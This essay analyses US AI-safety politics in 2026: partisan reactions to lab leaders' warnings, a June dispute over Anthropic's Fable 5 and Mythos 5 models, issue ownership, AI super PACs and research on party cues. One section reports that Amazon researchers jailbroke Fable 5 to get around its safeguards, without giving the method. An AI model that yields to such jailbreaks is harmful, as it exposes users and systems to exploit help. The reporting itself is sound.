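Trump dismissed the warnings within a day. At his golf resort in Ireland on September 13, he blamed them on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins," as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News,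 he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

House Speaker Mike Johnson reached a similar conclusion in milder terms. He rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer. According to Basu, he told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

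Sacks is right that no law stops a lab from slowing down, but a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, which no company can arrange by itself.

The episode is good evidence that lab leaders don't decide policy, since Musk's endorsement did not win over the president despite Musk's donations. But it is poor evidence that leaders merely adapt to power. Three of the best-known leaders publicly contradicted the White House, whereas a leader who took his positions from it would have kept quiet.

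Republican politicians didn't all follow Trump's cue either. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", and Senator John Kennedy worried about AI systems that "no longer work for us". Johnson defended Trump, saying Trump had meant only the predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years. The dissenters are a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those who agreed with Trump had less reason to talk to reporters. Even so, the dissent shows that a president's cue doesn't automatically settle his party's position.

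Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, went further. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers was running in a swing state seven weeks before an election, so worried voters may have influenced him more than Amodei did. But he credited Amodei by name, which a Republican candidate would be unlikely to do if he thought Amodei's politics had turned his own voters against the cause. This counts against both the view that partisan leaders undermine safety rules and the view that their words make no difference.

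None of this produced a law that month. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Instead, the House left early that week and did not expect to return until after the midterms. Party leaders control the legislative calendar, so they can stop a bill without persuading their own members to oppose it.

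### Why AI may resist a party label

On September 15, the day after Trump's posts, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared on the same stage in Washington at an event organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Sanders sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Bannon is a former Trump adviser and a leading voice of the populist right. Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

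Sanders and Bannon took opposite positions on China. Sanders called for a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. A treaty would require the two governments to trust each other enough to check compliance, a level of trust that a quarantine assumes is impossible.

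The Republican split goes beyond Bannon. On September 9, the same night Trump spoke to the party's convention in Dallas, a hard-right crowd across town watched Joe Allen, a critic of AI, debate Joe Lonsdale, an investor and early supporter of Leading the Future. Allen called data centers an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", which linked AI, a subject many conservatives find abstract, to immigration, on which they already had strong views. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, saw the event as a sign of the wider tension between the right's populists and its technology investors.

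Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has brought the populist side of this argument into Congress, where he is investigating AI's "existential risk". Politico said his campaign exposed a schism among Republicans, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Other Republicans also distrust the big labs but dismiss the warnings as a money grab, as Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported. Dislike of AI companies can therefore lead a Republican to support safety rules or to reject them as a trick.

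Democrats disagree mainly about how far to go. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. In *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) found Democratic strategists frustrated that party leaders had been slow to take up the public's anger at technology companies. Days later, House Democrats were planning a meeting on what to do, and former president Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

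Gage sorts the people fighting over AI policy into six factions that don't line up with the two parties. Republicans, for example, include both a "Tech Right" and "MAGA Populists". So many divisions that cut across party lines make it hard for voters to associate AI policy with one party, which may keep safety rules from becoming partisan.

The same divisions make rules harder to pass. A cross-party coalition can agree that something is wrong without reaching a consensus on what to do. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 20 want a ban on superintelligence, 25 want mandatory testing, 20 want to cut China off from American technology and 35 want no new rules. Sixty-five members from both parties would want action, but no plan would have more than 25 firm supporters. Testing would pass only if at least 26 others accepted it as second best, and those who want a ban might consider it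 a token measure. Some senators are looking for that kind of compromise. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower bill in September.

### The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models

If lab leaders only adapt to whoever holds power, it shouldn't matter much who runs a lab, and the government should treat rival labs alike when their models pose similar risks. But in June 2026 it treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI.

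Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Fable had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told administration officials about it on June 11. The next evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

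Sacks gave the administration's account on X, saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, officials had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. An official said that colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance were now having doubts.

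Anthropic's account differs on almost every point. The company said that the government had approved Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. The source also said that Anthropic had never refused to resolve the problem and had already cut off the foreign customer, a telecom company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find, and that applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases.

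The two sides may be describing the same phone calls. Amodei told officials that the jailbreak was not serious, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking took this to mean "no, we're not going to do anything".

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the Amazon report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic later tested, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her judgment still counts for more than the company's own.

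Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The two cases compare as follows.

| | Anthropic (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the government used** | An export control order | A request |
| **When it acted** | Three days after release | Before release |
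| **Immediate effect** | Every user lost access | Only government-approved partners got access |
| **How it ended** | The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days | OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, two weeks after news of the request |

Party loyalty explains little of this. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. did not protect OpenAI's model, and the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic before June. The clearest sign of partisanship came after the order, when Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security.

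The dispute looks mainly like a policy disagreement that bad relations made worse. Officials restrained both companies because they feared what the new models could do in a cyberattack. Personality helps explain why they treated Anthropic more harshly. One source said that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages", while Altman, in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), praised a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. Timing is a simpler explanation for some of the difference. OpenAI had not yet released its model and had just watched Anthropic lose two, so a polite request was enough.

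Anthropic adapted afterward by training a new filter to block the jailbreak and promising the government earlier access to its most advanced models. Ten weeks later, Amodei publicly contradicted the president anyway. So a lab leader's conduct can affect how the government treats a company, even if it doesn't change a party's position on regulation.

The White House consistently said that it was not licensing models. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that Trump's June 2 executive order rules out mandatory approval. But during the dispute, another official had said that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. Anthropic wanted Congress to put the government's power to block unsafe models into law, with a transparent process. With no such law in place, the administration imposed its strictest limit on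 an AI model and lifted it within three weeks, without a change of party.

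## The view that safety rules need a party behind them

In September 2026, both Republicans and Democrats called advanced AI dangerous, but the House left Washington without passing a safety law. Some advocates conclude that broad agreement isn't enough. On this view, a bill needs people who will give it votes and committee time and perhaps risk their seats for it, and in Congress those people usually belong to a party that has adopted the issue. These advocates consider a party label an acceptable drawback, because a rule that everyone mildly favors may never pass.

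Social media is the usual cautionary example. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalled that Congress never passed meaningful regulation in response to the argument over platforms after 2016. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

People who hold this view think that Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. may make safety rules look more Democratic, but that it also gives Democrats an opponent voters can recognize.

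### What it means to own an issue

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, built on it a theory of voting in which candidates try to get voters thinking about the problems their party has a reputation for solving. Petrocik compared news reports, voters' lists of important problems and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and voters' concerns affected their votes beyond what the standard predictors explained. Voters now trust Democrats more on health care, education and the environment, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and low taxes, according to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*.

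In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan tested where these reputations come from. He found that the party that owns an issue passes more major laws on it and spends more money on it, and that voters seem to reward the effort. Ownership therefore appeals to someone who wants an AI law. Egan rejected policy agreement and better results as explanations for the reputations, because Americans don't particularly like the owner's policies and national conditions don't detectably improve when it governs.

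Owning an issue is different from polarizing it. Egan limits ownership to "consensus issues", on which most people share a goal, such as longer and healthier lives. Voters don't share a goal on abortion or guns, so any position a party takes attracts some of them and repels others. Suppose 75 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans want mandatory testing of AI models, and most voters think Democrats would handle it better. Democrats then own the issue. If support were instead 85 percent among Democrats and 35 percent among Republicans, the issue would be polarized. Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a consensus goal, but Trump denied in his "hoax" post that there was anything to prevent. If his voters came to agree with him, Democrats would be left with a divisive issue.

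Issue ownership also has drawbacks. Egan found that lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on issues their party owns, because the party's activists are especially rigid about those issues. In the mid-1970s, labor unions helped defeat a national health insurance plan because it didn't go far enough toward universal coverage, even though Senator Edward Kennedy, the cause's best-known champion, cosponsored it.

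The electoral reward may also have shrunk. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found in *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era* that drawing attention to an issue a party owns changed the voting intentions of pure independents but not of partisans. The change among independents could still decide a close race.

It is less clear how long a party's early claim on AI would last. Egan found that the parties mostly own the same issues they did in the 1970s, but Green and Jennings show in their book on party competence that parties regularly gain and lose ownership of issues.

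### Making AI money toxic

In September 2026, five Democratic pollsters and strategists told Winsor that their party should claim AI as an issue before Republicans did. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Bernie Sanders, said which party voters would trust was "a true jump ball". The strategists blamed their party's delay partly on timid leaders and partly on money. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* also reported that some Democrats may fear losing more of their support in Silicon Valley. If so, the industry's money can influence politicians even when it isn't spent, because a candidate may keep quiet to avoid becoming a target.

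Guardrails Alliance wants to reverse that incentive. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched the super PAC in June with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It could not outspend Leading the Future. Its stated goal, which Gage quotes, is "to make AI money politically toxic". A donation helps a candidate by paying for advertisements, but if an opponent can win more votes by advertising the donation than the money buys, the candidate is better off refusing it. The model is the reaction against money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Andrabi (2026), a critic of AIPAC, writes that unprecedented numbers of congressional candidates now refuse its money.

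In October the group announced $1.2 million in advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, two Republicans and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

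Attacking a Democrat could help Democrats own an issue, since Republicans came to own taxes partly by disciplining their own politicians. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush agreed to a budget deal that raised taxes, and conservatives blamed the deal when he lost in 1992. Egan notes that as of 2012, no Republican in Congress had voted for a broad-based tax increase since.

Tomorrow Together is more openly partisan. Its founders, Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group put $2.5 million into advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Flaherty said at a conference after the midterms that Trump's opposition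 to regulation had given Democrats the lead on the issue. He was announcing a $1.1 million research project at the time, so he had reason to be optimistic. At the same conference, David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties favor regulation. That support makes the issue useful to the party that leads on it, but it also means Republicans could still take the lead from Democrats.

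The money may have become a liability. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed the public's mood, but the groups may just have preferred to back likely winners.

A campaign against AI money can't easily exempt the donors who want regulation. Guardrails Alliance supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. So did Public First, which Anthropic helps fund. Voters who had learned to distrust any candidate backed by AI money would have distrusted Bores too, and they might distrust a law that Anthropic had asked for.

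### The populist right's claim to the issue

Republicans who distrust Big Tech have a similar opportunity. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. In the Republican states, Trump voters were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI, and less likely to support candidates who wanted federal law to override state AI rules. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls rapid, lightly regulated AI development a "political loser" for the party. The survey shows what these voters prefer when asked about AI, but in November they also see each candidate's party on the ballot.

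The conservative case starts from work and family. Patheos' *AI as Political Issue* describes working-class Trump voters who fear for their jobs and cultural conservatives who see AI as a threat to education and human civilization. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has proposed a "Citizen Bill of Rights" for AI. Activists with ties to the Tea Party, the anti-government movement that reshaped the Republican Party after 2009, are protesting against data centers. One of their spokespeople told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

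Trump is the main obstacle to Republicans owning AI safety as an issue. If Egan is right that parties earn ownership by what they do in government, Republicans can hardly own AI safety while their president resists regulating it. A new nominee could change that in 2028. DeSantis may run again, and the strategists Winsor interviewed worried that Josh Hawley could outflank Democrats. People who care more about the rules than about either party would welcome such a contest.

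### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, is the best-known test of a one-party law. Egan notes that since 1945, Gallup had usually found Democrats ahead on health care, often by more than ten points. Despite agreement on the goal, the law passed the Senate 60 to 39 and the House 219 to 212 without a single Republican vote. Democrats lost 63 House seats that November.

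Republicans promised for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act. President Obama vetoed one repeal bill in 2016, but by 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They could also avoid the filibuster by using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. With 52 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, they could lose two Republican votes and still pass a bill. On July 28, 2017, three Republicans voted no, and the last repeal bill failed 49 to 51.

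By then about 20 million people had gained coverage, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's repeal bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured within a decade. Thirty-one states had accepted federal money to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Some had Republican governors, including John Kasich of Ohio, who lobbied against his party's plan. Hospitals and doctors' groups opposed it too. The law had been unpopular for most of its history, but opinion turned in its favor in early 2017, when people might lose it.

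Even so, the law survived repeal by one vote. John McCain, who cast the last of the three Republican votes against repeal, had argued days earlier that Democrats were wrong to force it through alone and that Republicans shouldn't do the same. His vote supports both sides of the argument about partisan lawmaking.

Other parts of the law did not survive.

| Part of the law | Who felt it | What happened |
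|---|---|---|
| Medicaid expansion | Low-income adults, hospitals and state budgets | Still in force in most states, though Congress added work requirements in 2025 |
| Ban on refusing people with existing illnesses | Patients and their families | Still in force |
| Penalty for going without insurance | People who didn't want to buy it | Congress cut it to zero in 2017 |
| Board to restrain Medicare spending | Doctors and hospitals facing lower payments | Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had any members |
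| Tax on expensive employer plans | Employers and unions | Congress repealed it in 2019, before it took effect |

The parts that visibly benefited people lasted. Congress removed parts that imposed costs on an identifiable group for a benefit few people would notice, such as slower growth in medical spending. Democrats supported some of these repeals, including that of the tax on employer plans, which the House passed 419 to 6.

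### Who would defend a safety rule?

A law that makes labs test their models is more like the spending board than like Medicaid. A few companies pay for it, and the public benefits when a disaster doesn't happen. If the law works, its opponents can point to the lack of disasters as proof that nobody needed it.

An AI testing requirement would have some protection that the health law lacked. Senate rules keep provisions with little effect on the budget out of reconciliation, so repealing the requirement would normally take 60 votes. It would also annoy far fewer people than a penalty on millions of households. But an administration could still neglect it. In 2017 Trump officials cut the health law's advertising budget by 90 percent without a vote in Congress.

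Some people already have a personal stake in AI rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who they say died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, appeared in an advertisement for Bores. Technology workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance. Many more people are angry about data centers near their homes. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Few of these people are asking for tests of whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. Because voters reward effort more than results, a party could win their trust on AI by restricting data centers while leaving the most dangerous models untested.

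Companies might also defend safety rules. Hospitals defended the health law because it brought them paying patients, and a lab that has already paid to comply with a safety law may not want competitors to escape it. Such support would help the law last, but it is also what Sacks meant by regulatory capture.

Legislators could instead attach testing requirements to something people would miss if it were repealed, such as a family's right to sue over harm to a child. Events could also create a constituency for the rules. After the midterms, Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together said that "more and worse AI incidents" were possible within a year and that her group wanted to be ready, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

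### One party or both?

Public First believes both parties have to own the issue because power alternates between them, according to Gage. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* argues that if one party becomes completely opposed to safety measures, there is little long-term hope of averting the dangers. Public First therefore works with one PAC for Republicans, another for Democrats and a third for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July it launched a $15 million project to build support among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

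Advocates of a partisan push reply that waiting for both parties can mean having no rule at all. Suppose a one-party law has a 60 percent chance of passing in 2029 and, if it passes, a 50 percent chance of surviving a change of government in 2033, while a two-party law has a 20 percent chance of passing and a 90 percent chance of surviving. Over the eight years to 2037, a rule would be in force for an average of 3.6 years under the one-party route and about 1.5 years under the two-party route. The two-party route does better only if its chance of passing exceeds about 47 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a one-party law turns the other party against any later one, but they show that durability is worth little if agreement is unlikely.

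Compromise can also weaken a law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the main bipartisan proposal. Hashim expects the large Democratic majorities to pass a stronger law in early 2027, one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models and has less power to override state laws.

But Democrats can't repeat 2010 yet, because they still need some Republican senators and, in practice, Trump's signature. Green and Jennings (2017), in *Party Reputations and Policy Priorities*, studied American and British government agendas since about 1950 and found support for their theory that divided government limits how far leaders can pursue their own party's issues. A party can still make progress on its issues under divided government, but it needs the other party's votes. For example, Egan credits Democrats with the health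 insurance laws of 1996 and 1997, which Bill Clinton signed after a Republican-controlled Congress passed them.

The leading party must also prefer passing the law to keeping the issue for its campaign. Several of Winsor's strategists called 2028 "the AI election". If Democrats pass a strong bill in 2027 and Trump signs it, he can claim part of the credit, and they lose some of the contrast they hope to run on.

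## Whether voters follow or reject the politics of company leaders

The campaign to make AI money toxic and the worry that partisan lab leaders will spoil safety rules both assume that voters care which business leaders back a candidate or a law. Political scientists have run many experiments on what people do when they learn a party leader's position, but much of the research on business leaders looks at what people buy. Evidence about customers doesn't settle how voters react, because someone can cancel a ChatGPT subscription over Brockman's donations and still want the same AI laws as before.

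### How party cues work

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how leaders shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). *Who Gets to Come In* (Afzal and Omosun, 2025) summarizes it as saying that most people rely on leaders in government and the media rather than working through complicated issues alone. In Zaller's model, a message first has to reach a person, who then accepts or resists it according to existing loyalties. Attentive citizens in both parties move the same way when party leaders agree, but move apart when the leaders disagree, because they know which position belongs to their own party.

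A lab leader's politics should therefore affect attentive voters first. Afzal and Omosun note that, among people who receive a cue, it tends to work best when the issue is complex or the person knows little about it. Frontier AI testing is complex, and few voters know much about it.

In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope separated loyalty to a party from agreement with its ideas. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on subjects such as abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology* describes how they randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered policy questions that didn't mention Trump. Another first read that he supported the liberal position, such as a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third read that he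 supported the conservative one.

Many people moved toward whichever position they had just heard Trump held. Those who moved most were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics. Conservatives became more likely to endorse a liberal policy when they heard that Trump did. If the same holds for AI, Trump's support for mandatory testing would lead many Republicans to accept it. Lab leaders may not have the same influence, since none of them leads a party.

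Party cues can also turn voters against a policy. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalyzed the experiments in a book on partisanship and found that a party's support for a policy raised support among its own voters and lowered it among the other party's. A cue can therefore widen a partisan gap by shifting both groups of voters.

The effects of party cues look smaller in ordinary news coverage. Skytte's *The effect of real-news party cues* tested two versions of each of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. A cue is harder to miss in a survey question that consists of little except "Trump supports this" than in an article that surrounds it with other information.

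The size of the effect also depends heavily on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, ran an experiment on 34 American policy issues and reanalyzed earlier data. The effect varied across issues by a third to two-thirds as much as it varies across existing studies. An effect measured on the minimum wage is therefore a poor guide to the effect on AI testing.

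Two findings help explain why party cues influence voters more on some issues than on others. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, found in two large experiments that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, which surveyed the same people twice, found that cues moved people less on issues they considered important. Voters' views on AI rules are probably vulnerable to party cues while voters know little about the rules, and would become less so if a serious incident made people care.

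Partisans also follow their party less readily when they learn that donors or lobbyists shaped its position. Publicity about the AI industry's political spending could therefore make Republican voters less willing to follow their party in opposing safety rules, while also making the donors look more partisan.

### Arguments against a party leader's position

If a president calls the danger of AI a hoax, his supporters might stop listening to evidence. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) gives some support to this concern. In the study, Americans saw strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and about a bill to give legal status to some young immigrants, along with the parties' positions. People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed only mildly divided, but followed their own party when the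 division seemed sharp, even if it had the weaker argument. Sharp division also made them more confident in their opinions.

A larger experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found voters more open to persuasion. As they describe in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. According to MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an account by two of the researchers, more than 5,000 Trump and Joe Biden voters each gave opinions on five of the issues in September 2021. Before each answer, they saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding to be a poor way of getting reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that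 Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

The most important comparison is between "both" and "argument only". In a hypothetical case, a message lowers support for waterboarding by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and learning Trump's view raises it by 5. If people treat these as separate pieces of evidence, those who see both will end up where they started. If loyalty to Trump stops them from taking in the argument, they will end up close to 5 points higher. The researchers found that people treated the two as separate evidence. Leaders' positions moved people, and arguments moved them by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several additional checks.

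Both studies can be right, because Druckman and colleagues varied how far apart the parties seemed, while Tappin and colleagues varied whether people knew their own leader's position. Tappin and colleagues also left out the supporting arguments that partisan media would normally supply along with a leader's view. Their results still count against the idea that Trump's "hoax" post put Republican voters beyond persuasion. But the changes in opinion were small, and advocates would have to reach many people many times.

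### When a chief executive takes a side

In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (2019), Chatterji and Toffel tested whether CEO activism, an executive's public stand on a political or social question, affects policy opinions and purchases. They studied an Indiana religious freedom law that critics said would allow businesses to discriminate against same-sex couples. Hearing that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, shared this concern made people less supportive of the law. But the concern had a similar effect when it was attributed to other prominent figures, so the argument seems to have mattered more than Cook's endorsement of it. Cook's stand also made people, especially supporters of same-sex marriage, more willing to buy Apple products.

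Cook was commenting on one law and wasn't campaigning for a party. Musk did much more, and public opinion of him split by party. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28 percent in August 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30 to 75 percent. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites these polls and estimates the sales Tesla lost as a result.

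Tesla's American sales could have stalled for many reasons, including an aging range of cars and new competitors. To separate politics from these causes, Gillingham and colleagues compared monthly registrations of electric and hybrid vehicles in every American county with the county's vote in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Anger at Musk's politics should put off buyers mainly in Democratic areas, while an aging range should put them off everywhere. The researchers took October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, as the point when his politics became prominent.

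The simplest method, comparing changes in Tesla sales between Democratic and Republican counties, works only if those changes would have been the same without Musk's politics. But before October 2022 Tesla had been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties, perhaps because of their residents' concern for the environment. The researchers therefore used two other methods.

| Method | What it assumes would have happened without Musk's politics | Estimated loss, October 2022 to April 2025 |
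|---|---|---|
| Break in the trend | Tesla would have kept gaining in Democratic counties at its earlier pace | 1.02 million cars |
| Comparison with other electric cars and hybrids | The difference between Democrats' and Republicans' tastes would have changed in the same way for Teslas and their rivals | 1.26 million cars |

The first method compares a hypothetical county made up entirely of Democrats with one made up entirely of Republicans. Before October 2022, monthly Tesla purchases in the Democratic county were growing relative to the Republican one by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterward, they were shrinking relative to it by about 0.05 each month. Because of this change of about 0.2 cars a month, by April 2025, 30 months later, monthly purchases in the Democratic county were about 6 cars per 10,000 below the old trend.

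The second method has to allow for buyers who switched to rivals. If a Democrat buys a Hyundai instead of a Tesla, Tesla's sales fall by one and its rivals' rise by one, so the difference between them changes by two. By the first method's estimate, rivals gained almost exactly as many sales as Tesla lost, so the researchers halved the measured difference to get Tesla's loss.

The two losses equal 67 and 83 percent of Tesla's actual sales in the period. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that by early 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150 percent higher without Musk's politics. Industry analysts doubted this when Axios asked them for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars. Adding the estimated losses to actual sales implies that it would otherwise have sold 1 million to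 1.1 million a year. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Sales of other electric cars and hybrids kept rising faster in Democratic counties after October 2022, while Tesla's trend reversed. But the estimated total loss depends on an assumption about what Tesla's sales would otherwise have been over two and a half years, and a rival's new model that appealed especially to Democrats could inflate it. Musk endorsed Trump almost two years after buying Twitter, so the early losses may reflect anger at mass layoffs there or at looser moderation of extremist posts rather than at his party politics. The decline appeared to accelerate in late 2024, however, when Musk became closely linked with Trump.

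Tesla did not gain enough Republican customers to make up for the Democrats it lost over Musk's politics. Gillingham and colleagues cite a YouGov survey from March 2025 in which 71 percent of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Among Republican voters, 3 percent said he drew them toward Tesla and 7 percent said he put them off.

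### From Tesla to all electric cars

*Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles* (Flores, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that Musk's politics also changed what people thought of other companies' electric cars. It reports five surveys, ending in March 2025, on Americans' willingness to take 30 actions that would cut greenhouse gas emissions. Buying an electric car was the most polarizing action. Over time, liberals became less willing to buy Teslas, and then electric cars in general, while conservatives did not become more willing to buy either. If Musk's politics caused the wider decline, that would suggest that a leader's party label can spread from a company to its whole field, which would make his case more relevant to AI safety law.

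According to Jalopnik's *Liberal Americans Cool On All EVs, Not Just Teslas*, the general drop in interest in electric cars came from liberals who disliked Musk. Liberals who liked him were about as interested as before. Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, offered a less political explanation in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025). She said Teslas had the best charging network, so people who ruled them out may have found other electric cars less attractive.

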